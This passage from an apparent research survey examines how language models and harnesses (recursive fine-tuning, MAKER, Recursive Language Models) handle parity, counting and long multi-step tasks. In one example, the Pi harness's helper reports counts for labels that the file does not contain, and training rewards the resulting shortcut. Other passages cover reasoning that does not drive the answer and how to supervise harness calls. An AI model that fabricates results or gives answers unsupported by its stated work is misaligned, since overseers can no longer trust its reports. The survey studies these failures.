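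*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) extends the result to a one-layer transformer. Any gradient-based training with finite precision needs a very large number of updates without intermediate targets, but a single update is enough if training includes those targets and supplies the correct earlier values at every step (teacher forcing). If the model has to build on values it produced itself, it can learn efficiently only with extra data that lets it check those values.

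These proofs explain why worked steps help at the lengths used in training. They don't guarantee that the model will continue correctly on longer strings. A person also has to supply the decomposition. With teacher forcing, the model is never trained to continue from a wrong value. This matters if errors in a model's own history lead to more errors, as Sinha and colleagues found for models that answered without written reasoning.

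### Training on short strings and testing on long ones

*Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (Anil et al., 2022) compared several ways of teaching parity to language models. Models fine-tuned on only strings and answers failed on strings longer than those in training, and larger models did no better. Fine-tuning on scratchpads didn't solve the problem either. Putting a few scratchpad examples in the prompt of a pretrained model, without fine-tuning it on the task, worked much better.

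A few examples in a prompt did more than training on many, possibly because fine-tuning rewards any rule that works at the trained lengths, including one tied to particular positions. A prompted model may instead rely on more general copying and pattern-following that it has already learned.

Lee and Kim (2023) report in *Recursion of Thought* an even larger gap between performance at trained lengths and at longer ones. They trained models to write special markers that open a separate context for each subproblem and bring back only its answer. Fine-tuned this way, GPT-3 was almost perfect at adding 48-digit numbers and multiplying 16-digit ones. A transformer with only 536,000 parameters learned to add 64-digit numbers, and an answer counted as correct only if every intermediate step was also right.

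Yet a model trained on 8-digit multiplication couldn't do 16-digit multiplication. Models with ordinary scratchpads were also nearly perfect on problems whose working fitted into their context of 2,048 tokens. So the separate contexts made room for longer working but didn't teach the models a procedure they could apply at any length. Lee and Kim suspected a basic limitation of transformers.

### A model that calls itself on a shorter string

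Later work on parity suggests that the architecture can't be the whole reason. In *Re-Tuning*, Pasewark, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned LLaMA 7B and 13B, two older open models from Meta. They made three versions of each model. One gave only the answer, another wrote the running parities first, and the third called itself on a shorter string. The training strings had up to 21 bits, while the test strings had up to 60, with 100 strings at each length tested.

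At 40 bits, the recursive versions of both models were right more than 90% of the time. Beyond 40 bits, the answer-only and scratchpad versions did no better than guessing.

To find the parity of 101, the recursive model writes a call for the parity of 01, the string without its first bit. A small program then stops the model and puts the new question into an empty context, where the same model continues making calls in this way until it reaches a case short enough to answer directly. The parity of 01 is 1, so the program adds a 1 after the call in the original context. The model then combines this with the first bit (1 ⊕ 1 = 0) and answers 0.

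Each recursive call copies out the rest of the string, so the next bit is always at the front. For 101, the scratchpad version wrote only "1 1 0", without positions or the bits themselves, so it had to locate each new bit in the original string. The recursive version may therefore have done better because it rewrote the remaining string, not because it worked in separate contexts. Pasewark and colleagues didn't include a scratchpad that also rewrote the string after each bit, which would have separated these two explanations. They also used some longer problems when choosing which saved copy of each model to report. They did this for all three methods, so the comparison is still fair, but the results probably overstate slightly how far each method extends to longer problems.

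A smaller model, Galactica 1.3B, shows the difference between trained and longer lengths more clearly:

| Version of Galactica 1.3B | Parity results (training strings had up to 21 bits) |
|---|---|
| Answer only | At chance from 15 bits |
| Scratchpad | Near-perfect up to 30 bits |
| Recursive | Near-perfect up to 45 bits |

The answer-only version failed within its own training range, as we would expect from the learnability proofs, and both kinds of worked steps fixed this. The model then succeeded up to about 9 bits beyond its training range with the scratchpad, and up to about 24 bits beyond it with recursion. With Galactica 125M, a tenth of the size, all three versions were at chance or worse from 30 bits.

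### The errors that remain

Pasewark and colleagues examined the calls of the recursive LLaMA 7B on 20 problems at each length. They found few errors of any kind on strings shorter than 40 bits. On longer strings, most errors were in computing a step, where the model either wrongly combined a right answer from its call or got the shortest case wrong. It seldom made a wrong call. On addition problems, however, it often miscopied the remaining digits when making a call.

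This surprised them, since deciding whether to flip one bit seems easier than adding two digits. The length of the contexts may explain it. The outermost context for a 40-bit string contains all 40 bits and a copy of 39 of them, followed by the returned value, which makes it longer than any context in training. A 40-bit problem has 19 contexts with more than 21 bits, and if all the errors occurred in those, an error rate of about 0.6% per context would lower accuracy to 90%.

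At that rate, accuracy would still be about 82% at 60 bits. But Pasewark and colleagues claim an advantage over the other methods only below 60 bits, so the error rate probably rises as contexts get longer. The errors that remain after training therefore seem to fit the third explanation, in which the model performs the steps but sometimes gets one wrong.

The training data has to include enough short cases. In Pasewark and colleagues' tests on addition, the recursive LLaMA 7B scored 69% on 50-digit numbers, but 0% when they trained it on the natural mixture of lengths, in which the shortest cases made up far less than 1% of the examples. With so few of these cases, the model had hardly seen the step that ends the recursion.

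### What the model sees at each step

Two papers from 2026 study this kind of recursion more generally. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang, Srebro and Li describe a model with two commands. One opens a context for a subproblem, and the other closes it and returns only the answer, not the working, to the context that opened it. The open contexts form a stack. The model reads only the top one, and the rest are stored elsewhere.

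They prove that such a model can carry out computations exponentially longer than any context it reads. This matters little for parity, since the working for 100 bits takes only about a thousand tokens. Their experiments are more relevant because the evaluation covered the steps as well as the answers. They trained small transformers from scratch on an exact solver's search steps to decide who wins from given positions in 4 × 4 Go.

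| Training format | Right winner | Right winner with valid steps | Whole search reproduced on longer problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| All steps in one text | 96.9% | 81.6% | 1.0% |
| One text, with finished work erased | 96.5% | 90.6% | 5.6% |
| Recursive | 99.2% | 96.9% | 38.5% |

The first two columns concern problems like those in training. In about 15% of cases, the model that kept everything in one text named the right winner without a valid search to support it. So training on correct steps doesn't ensure that the steps produce the answer, particularly when the answer has only two possible values, as in parity.

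The recursive format was much better on longer problems, but it still failed on most of them. Yang, Srebro and Li also fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model to solve logic puzzles recursively. It scored 95% on medium puzzles and 64% on puzzles harder than any it was trained on, where guessing gives 50%.

### Why hiding the rest helps

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, separated the effects of copying and hiding. They trained two copies of the same six-layer transformer on the same worked solutions, with the same correct next token at every point. The copies differed only in what they could access. One had access to everything written so far, and the other only to the current subproblem and any answers returned to it.

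The problems were expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), with only the last digit of each result kept. In this example, double(2) is 4, the square of 4 is 16, whose last digit is 6, and adding 1 gives 7. With enough examples, both copies became almost perfect on problems like those in training, but they performed very differently on longer ones.

| Length of the working, compared with the training limit | Sees only the subproblem | Sees everything |
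|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 times | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 times | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 times | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 2 to 2.5 times | 98.6% | 10.6% |
| More than 5 times | 76.4% | 9.7% |

With ten possible digits, 10% is about what guessing would give. The restricted copy got worse only when some subproblems were longer than any in training. This supports the idea that long contexts caused the remaining parity errors in *Re-Tuning*, where each call passes on nearly the whole string.

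Yang and colleagues explain the difference by assuming that training finds the simplest rule that fits the examples. A network given the full text can fit them with a rule that doesn't use the subproblem, such as copying a number that happens to match the answer. They prove that if such a rule is simpler than every rule based on the subproblem alone, it must fail on some subproblem from training when the surrounding text changes. The network might solve a step inside a familiar solution but get the same step wrong when it appears by itself.

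To test this, they planted shortcuts in the training data, then evaluated the models on problems where the shortcuts no longer worked. In one case, a number returned by an early subproblem always equalled the final answer during training. When it no longer did, the copy with access to everything scored 7.0% and gave the planted number 92.7% of the time. The restricted copy, which had no access to that number, scored 87.3%.

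This is strong evidence that a network will use an available shortcut, but weaker evidence about ordinary training, where nobody has planted one. Length is a plausible shortcut in parity scratchpads. If no training example has more than 21 running values, a rule such as "answer by the twenty-first value" fits all of them, and it would make the model stop early on a longer string. A recursive model is less likely to learn this rule, because each context contains only one call and one combining step. Nobody has checked whether scratchpad models fail at parity in this way, though it would be easy to count the lines they write.

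### Using the decomposition only to make labels

In all these methods, the model still writes out the steps when it answers. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (Shin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the decomposition only during training. The model first learns small problems. A larger problem is then split into parts, the model answers each part, and a fixed rule combines the answers into a label. The model trains on the larger problem with this label and learns to answer it directly. The process then repeats with larger problems.

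They compared the result with a simpler use of the same decomposition, in which the original model answers each part at test time and the rule combines its answers.

| Task | Original model, answering directly | Original model, with decomposition at test time | After training, answering directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes through 2 to 13 rooms | 0.0% | 88.6% | 80.9% |
| Adding numbers of 8 to 23 digits | 0.0% | 23.2% | 93.7% |
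| Longest run in 11 to 83 symbols | 59.8% | 87.9% | 97.6% |
| Text-processing commands with 2 to 6 steps | 5.2% | 94.9% | 88.1% |

Decomposing at test time did better than the trained model on routes and commands, where the combining rule is always valid. For addition, the rule joins the sums of separate blocks of digits, so decomposing at test time gives a wrong answer whenever a carry crosses from one block to the next. Shin and colleagues removed problems with such carries from training, and the trained model still learned to carry across the boundaries.

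The longest-run task is the closest to counting. The model has to report the longest stretch of one repeated symbol. The rule keeps the longer of the runs found in two halves of a string, so it misses runs that cross the middle. As with majority, average accuracy was high despite a group of strings on which the method fails. The trained model scored 97.6% overall, but its accuracy was almost zero on strings where the crossing run was three symbols longer than any run within either half.

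A similar filter would work badly for majority. Suppose it splits each nine-bit string into three blocks of three and keeps the string for training only if all three blocks have the same majority. Every label would be correct, but the filter would remove every string with four or five ones, the only strings in which changing a single bit can change the answer. This is because three blocks with a majority of ones contain at least six ones in total, and three with a majority of zeros contain at most three.

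For parity, the rule is valid on every string, so no filter is needed. But correct labels were already easy to produce, since a one-line program can label any string, and the answer-only models in *Re-Tuning* failed despite being trained on them. Training on composed labels would still train the network to give the answer directly, so there is little reason to expect it to work better for long parities. Shin and colleagues did not test it.

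### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs no worked examples because it rewards the model's own correct outputs, but the model has to produce a correct output first. Shin and colleagues tested a small transformer that had trained only on one or two operations. It had to apply five operations to a string in turn and write the result of each. Reinforcement learning alone left its accuracy at 0%, because the model never got a chain right.

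Brief training on composed solutions, 77% of which were correct, raised accuracy to 11.5%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 19.2%. When a program gave the original model one operation at a time, it solved 77.3% of the same chains. The model could therefore perform most of the steps, but even after both kinds of training it usually failed to link five of them in one output.

Parity has the opposite problem, since guessing earns the reward half the time. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), Tsilivis and colleagues studied a transformer whose training data mixed many short parity answers with a few long worked ones. With next-token prediction alone, the model needed extreme amounts of data or computation to solve the task. Reinforcement learning afterwards made it succeed, and its responses became longer.

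A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a share p of the model's outputs work through every bit and are always right, and the rest are guesses. If the model then trains only on its correct outputs, the share of worked ones becomes:

p′ = p / (p + (1 − p)/2) = 2p / (1 + p)

For parity, each round doubles the odds that the model works through the string, so a model that starts at 1% passes 50% after seven rounds. For majority, if a shortcut is right 80% of the time, the odds would grow by only a quarter each round, and passing 50% would take 21 rounds. Reinforcement learning should therefore teach a model to work through parity sooner than majority, even though parity is harder to answer directly.

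Errors in the working weaken the effect. If the model misreads 1% of the bits, its full working on a 100-bit string gives the right parity only 56.6% of the time, and the odds that it works through the string grow by about 13% per round. A penalty for long answers could easily outweigh that benefit. This calculation assumes that worked outputs already exist, so it explains how a model comes to use a decomposition more often, but not how it finds one.

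### Does the habit carry over to new tasks?

A model that learns to compute parity step by step may not approach other problems that way. Pasewark and colleagues trained a separate model for each task, and the experiments on Go and on expressions each covered only one kind of problem. None of these experiments tested whether a model trained to decompose parity would work through a majority question without being shown how.

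*Compositional Self-Improvement* provides some indirect evidence. The original model was trained on 119 single commands and could write 118 of them correctly, but when an instruction listed several steps, about 70% of its answers contained only one command. Training had caused this under-execution, since every example the model had seen needed just one command. After a round of practice with two-command answers, it wrote the right number of commands for most lengths.

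The model's new habit carried over only partly to commands it had learned singly. Shin and colleagues held 30 commands out of the multi-step examples but kept training the model on them one at a time. After three rounds, it solved 88% of new multi-step problems whose commands had all appeared in the multi-step examples, 73% of those with one held-out command, and 46% of those made up entirely of held-out commands.

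Reasoning models write out steps for a much broader range of tasks, including some that their developers may never have considered. But Dai and Fan found that some reasoning models described a valid way to count and then didn't count, so the habit of describing a procedure can extend to tasks where the model doesn't complete it.

A direct test would fine-tune one copy of a model on parity problems worked out bit by bit and another on parity answers alone. Both would then answer majority and counting questions without being told to show steps. If the first copy wrote a line for every bit, it would have learned to decompose problems other than parity, but if those lines were running parities in answer to a majority question, it would have learned only the format of its training examples.

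## Does it help to put code or separate calls in charge of the steps?

Developers can also change the harness instead of the network. The harness is the program that controls the input to each model call and what happens to the output. The recursive LLaMA models in the parity experiment already used a small one, which opened a new context for each shorter string.

A harness can divide the work in three ways:

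| Arrangement | Who chooses the decomposition | Who performs the steps | What ensures that every step happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model writes a program that counts | The model | The computer | The program |
| A fixed program splits the input and calls the model on each piece | The programmer | The model, one piece per call | The fixed program |
| The model decides when to call itself | The model | The model's calls and any code it writes | Only the model's own code, if it puts the calls in a loop |

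### Counting by code

In Python, the parity of a string is `bits.count("1") % 2`, and its majority is `2 * bits.count("1") > len(bits)`. Both expressions work equally well on five bits and five million. The model only has to write the code, and the computer does the counting.

If the string appears only in the conversation, the model has to retype it into the program, and a copying error can make the answer wrong even when the program is correct. A harness can avoid this by storing the string in a variable that the model refers to by name.

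Retyping might also explain why a tool for running code widened the gap between categories in Ríos-García and colleagues' test. A program that splits a list at its vertical bars should count cities and chemicals equally well, so the gap probably came from what the models typed into the program, or from whether they ran one at all.

### A million calls, one move each

In the second arrangement, a fixed program calls the model. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used this arrangement in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their system, MAKER, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. The reasoning models that Shojaee and colleagues tested had collapsed at about 8 disks.

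Each call asked GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, for a single move. The prompt contained the current position, the previous move and a rule for choosing the next move. The rule alternates between moving the smallest disk one peg in a fixed direction and making the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk, so the model never has to plan. The model returned its move and the new position, which the program passed to the next call. The program discarded replies that were too long or in the wrong format, because they were more likely to be wrong.

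The program also asked for each move several times, until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If a reply is right with probability p and all the wrong replies agree with each other, the right answer wins with probability:

P(right move) = pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

Suppose p is 99.8%. Without voting, a run of a million moves has practically no chance of finishing without an error. Requiring a lead of two votes raises the chance to 1.5%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.2%.

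The calculation assumes that the right answer is the most common one at every step, which wasn't true of the hardest moves Pushkin and Abbé found in Checkers Jumping. If the model is right only 40% of the time at some step, the right answer reaches a three-vote lead in 23% of cases.

MAKER is good evidence that a model can perform a very long procedure when a program keeps track of its progress and makes it continue. But the programmers had chosen the decomposition and written the rule. Calling a model once per bit to compute parity would be largely pointless, because a program that can carry the running value between calls can also flip it. Separate calls are worth making only when a step needs judgement that is hard to write as code.

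### Separate contexts and honest reasoning

In an earlier experiment, *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) used separate calls for a different reason, to study whether a model's stated reasoning determines its answer. The model broke a question into subquestions, answered each in its own context, and then gave a final answer based on the results.

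The researchers tested faithfulness by cutting the reasoning short or planting a mistake in it. If the answer stays the same, the reasoning probably had little influence on it. Answers changed more often when subquestions were answered in separate contexts than with ordinary written reasoning, although accuracy was somewhat lower. A model that sees only a subquestion can't easily bias its reply towards an answer it already favours for the full question. The model tested is now old, but this mechanism doesn't depend on the model's age.

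### Recursive Language Models

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, let the model choose the decomposition. Their harness, the Recursive Language Model (RLM), works as follows:

1. The harness stores the user's text as a variable in a Python session. It gives the model the text's length and a few other facts, but not the whole text.
2. The model writes code to inspect parts of the text and split it up.
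3. The harness runs the code and returns a shortened version of whatever it printed. The variables stay in memory for the next round.
4. The code can call a function that sends a piece of text to a language model and returns the reply. Inside a loop, one such line can make thousands of calls.
5. The rounds continue until the model marks something as its final answer.

The test on OOLONG, a benchmark about combining information from a long text, resembles counting. The text lists thousands of general-knowledge questions, and a typical task is to decide whether questions about places are more common than questions about people. The text doesn't include these labels, so each question has to be labeled before the labels can be counted. In OOLONG-Pairs, the task is to find every pair of users whose questions meet certain conditions.

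GPT-5 wrote the code, and the smaller GPT-5-mini answered the calls when there was one level of them:

| Set-up | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 reads the text directly | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| RLM with code but no calls | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| RLM with one level of calls | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| RLM with up to three levels of calls | 58.0 | 76.0 |

On OOLONG, code alone did worse than reading the text. Zhang and colleagues observed that models without calls resorted to keywords to label the questions, which is a shortcut even if the program then counts the labels exactly. On OOLONG-Pairs, code alone accounts for about three-quarters of the gain from one level of calls, probably because a loop can produce a long list of pairs that the model would otherwise have to write out.

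The improvement from 44 to 56 is only about six of the 50 OOLONG tasks, so some of it could be luck. Qwen3-Coder, an open model, also gained 12 points, which makes luck less likely. But its score dropped from 48 to 26 when its calls could make further calls. Zhang and colleagues attribute its poor results with deeper nesting to its frequent syntax errors, which also spoiled the work of the nested calls.

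The harness does not check that a decomposition is valid. One example in the RLM's prompt splits a text into chunks, asks the same question about each and combines the answers. For majority, this means finding the majority in each chunk and then taking a vote between the chunks, which can give the wrong answer.

### Hints, examples and a little training

Worked examples in the prompt strongly affected the RLM's first decomposition. On OOLONG, they improved both GPT-5's first decomposition and its final score, even when the examples were unrelated to the task. The model often recovered from a poor first attempt, but that attempt still affected the result.

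Another comparison bears directly on the gap between stating a procedure and performing it. LongCoT-mini is a set of hard problems made up of subproblems that depend on each other. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 hints on how to break them down:

| Set-up | Solved without hints | Solved with hints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 answering directly | 38.7% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.2 in the RLM | 50.6% | 65.6% |

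On the logic problems, the hints cut GPT-5.2's direct score from 54% to 19%, while the RLM with hints solved 99%. So the model got worse when it tried to follow a decomposition in one long text, but it could follow a similar one when a program stored the intermediate answers. The two sets of hints weren't identical, though, because the RLM's also explained how to delegate and check each subproblem. The RLM did poorly without hints, solving only 6% of the mathematics problems, compared with 26% for GPT-5.2 answering directly.

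Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 1,000 examples of a larger model using the RLM. Qwen3-8B's scores in the harness rose by a median of 28% over four tasks, although the training examples came from unrelated tasks. Some of the gain may have come from learning to operate the harness. The larger model had misused the command for submitting a final answer in 16% of its turns, and the researchers corrected such mistakes before training.

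### Training on short inputs and testing on long ones

A year later, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab tested whether a model can learn a decomposition on short inputs and reuse it on inputs 2 to 64 times longer (*Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, 2026). They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-30B, an open model, on short versions of six tasks. The table shows scores out of 100 on the longer versions, before and after training.

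| Task | Length compared with training | Model reads the text directly | Code without calls | RLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a numbered repeat of a passage (MRCRv2) | 64 times | 0 → 1 | 0 → 56 | 2 → 88 |
| Follow links in a graph (GraphWalks) | 2 to 8 times | 8 → 8 | 14 → 84 | 30 → 98 |
| Mixed reading tasks (LongBench-Pro) | 8 times | 30 → 37 | 11 → 28 | 26 → 40 |
| OOLONG | 8 times | 32 → 32 | 14 → 0 | 32 → 60 |
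| OOLONG-Pairs | 4 times | 24 → 28 | 10 → 34 | 18 → 75 |
| Pick the best answer from a long list (Ada-LEval) | 16 times | 28 → 36 | 16 → 32 | 24 → 46 |

Code was enough for following links, but not for OOLONG, where each item needs a judgement. The training seems to have improved the program more than the judgements. When the researchers trained on OOLONG alone, the calls' accuracy at labelling questions in the longer texts rose only from 82% to 84%.

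In one pair of runs, the trained model wrote essentially the same program for a text with 787 questions and a text with 6,374. The program split the text, sent the questions out in batches of 20 and counted the labels, making 41 calls for the first text and 321 for the second. The label counts it printed for the second text add up to 6,374, so it skipped no questions. With about one label in six wrong, the procedure is accurate enough to tell which of two labels is more common but not to find the parity of either count.

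A harness can also learn a shortcut. Pi, a coding harness with helper agents, asked a helper to run a shell command counting the lines labelled "numeric value", although the file contained no labels. The helper reported 12 lines for that label and 1 for another. Pi answered that "numeric value" was more common, which happened to be right, and training rewarded the answer. On a file eight times as long, Pi made the same requests, received the same two numbers and gave the same answer, which was now wrong.

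Learning from the six short tasks transferred only weakly to eight harder benchmarks. For the harder benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 study examples of each kind of task, propose a program that would solve it, and build synthetic tasks that the same program could solve. They then fine-tuned a stronger model, Qwen3.8-27B, on about 9,500 worked examples from these synthetic tasks. The resulting model, RLM-27B, scored 58.5 on average, up from 46.1, and needed about a third as many rounds.

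The gain is real, but the synthetic tasks were not independent of the tests. Claude had seen what each kind of test looked like, and some of the synthetic tasks had the same instructions as the test tasks, with different texts. RLM-27B learned to use decompositions that another model had found for it.

### Told to hand over, and trained to

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether a model would pass work to a new copy of itself. They took 87 tasks that RLM-27B usually solved and built 2,000 chains of four tasks, in which each correct answer unlocked the next task. In the first condition, the model worked through the whole chain in a single context. In the second, the prompt told it to hand the remaining tasks to a new copy after each correct answer. In the third, the prompt did not include this instruction, but the researchers had fine-tuned the model on synthetic examples of handing over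 tasks.

| RLM-27B's success rate | One context | Told to hand over | Trained to hand over |
|---|---|---|---|
| First task | 96% | 83% | 94% |
| Second task, if reached | 84% | 80% | 90% |
| Third task, if reached | 83% | 83% | 96% |
| Fourth task, if reached | 83% | 85% | 95% |
| All four | 55% | 47% | 78% |

We don't know whether the model would hand over unprompted, because the one-context condition had no command for handing over. When told to hand over, it did so almost every time. It handed over an average of 2.06 times per chain, the same as the average number of times it unlocked a further task.

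The instruction still lowered the success rate, and nearly all of the loss came on the first task, before any handover. The most likely cause is the long instruction itself, which every new copy also received. After training, the model handed over just as reliably without the instruction and did much better on the later tasks than it had in a single context.

The researchers used a script to add the handover steps to the model's training examples, so the model didn't discover the habit itself. The same training lowered the original Qwen3.8-27B's success rate from 19% to 10%. Passing on the rest of a chain helps only if the model can solve its current task.

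### What went wrong in a reproduction

*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, March 2026) tested the RLM with two other open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, on S-NIAH and OOLONG. S-NIAH asks for one phrase or number hidden in a long text. The OOLONG texts were mostly shorter than those in the original experiment.

| Set-up | DeepSeek, S-NIAH | Kimi, S-NIAH | DeepSeek, OOLONG | Kimi, OOLONG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
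| Direct | 100 | 100 | 0 | 87 |
| One level of calls | 85 | 90 | 42 | 60 |
| Two levels of calls | 70 | 90 | 34 | 55 |

Both models could find the hidden item by reading, so the calls only gave them more chances to fail. DeepSeek's average time on S-NIAH rose from 3.6 seconds to 89 seconds with one level of calls and 345 with two. On one OOLONG task, it spent 12 minutes labelling questions and checking results it already had. Kimi sometimes failed to follow the required format and returned a line of Python that would print the answer instead of the answer itself.

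DeepSeek's rise from 0 to 42 is also partly due to format. Wang found that in the direct run the model had worked out answers but put them inside long explanations, which the grader rejected.

In another failure, DeepSeek ignored the text and answered a question about "magic numbers" with the numbers that physicists use for stable atomic nuclei. The question asked for the magic numbers "for unknown", which looks like an unfilled template, so a flaw in the test may partly explain the failure.

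Wang ran each condition once on 20 examples, so the difference between 85% and 100% is three examples. The larger drops, such as Kimi's on OOLONG, are harder to attribute to chance. Wang concludes that deeper recursion makes models overthink, but GPT-5 improved on OOLONG-Pairs with each added level. Extra levels seem to help when the model writes reliable code and the task needs many judgements, and to hurt otherwise.

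### Does this repair the failure or avoid it?

Using code to count does not repair the network, because the computer performs the procedure. A network that loses count at 100 letters still does so when it has to count them itself.

The objection is weaker when the model answers the calls. GPT-4.1-mini made a million moves itself, but it lacked a way to keep its place and something to keep it going. If models fail because errors accumulate or because they stop early, supplying these addresses the cause. Testing RLM-27B without its harness could show whether training in a harness also changes what the network can do alone, but Zhang and colleagues compare its scores only inside the harness.

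Supervision may not require the network to work alone, since factored cognition always assumed separate assistants. A harness also records its calls, so a supervisor can see which pieces of the input they covered without relying on the model's account. However, the RLM lets the model either return a variable that its code has computed or type a final answer itself. A typed answer might not follow from the calls, so a harness meant for supervision should accept only the variable.

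### Tools that the model leaves unused

A tool helps only if the model uses it. Before its extra training, Qwen3.8-27B made at least one call in only 43% of its runs in the RLM, although the prompt urged it to delegate. After the training, the model (RLM-27B) did so in 97%.

A model can sometimes do well with few separate calls. On LongReason, which hides a short puzzle in a long text, Qwen3.8-27B made almost no calls and still scored 85%. On OOLONG-Real, where a typical task is to count dice rolls in transcripts of a tabletop game, it averaged 7 calls and scored 33%. RLM-27B averaged 51 calls and scored 43%, but a version trained by reinforcement learning scored 50% with 24. The number of calls is therefore a poor measure of how well a model chooses when to make them.

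A better definition is that a model fails to choose a tool when it answers wrongly without the tool and would have answered correctly with it. A tester could give the model the same strings with no tool, with an optional tool and with a required one. Suppose it gets 55% of parities right without code, 82% when code is optional and 100% when code is required. The 18-point gap between optional and required code is then due to failures to choose the tool. If the model's decision to run code doesn't depend on the string, it ran code on 60% of the strings when code was optional.

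In practice, whether a model writes code probably does depend on the string, since a thousand bits seem to need a program and five look easy enough to answer directly. A model that used code only for long strings could still get a short one like 11000 wrong.
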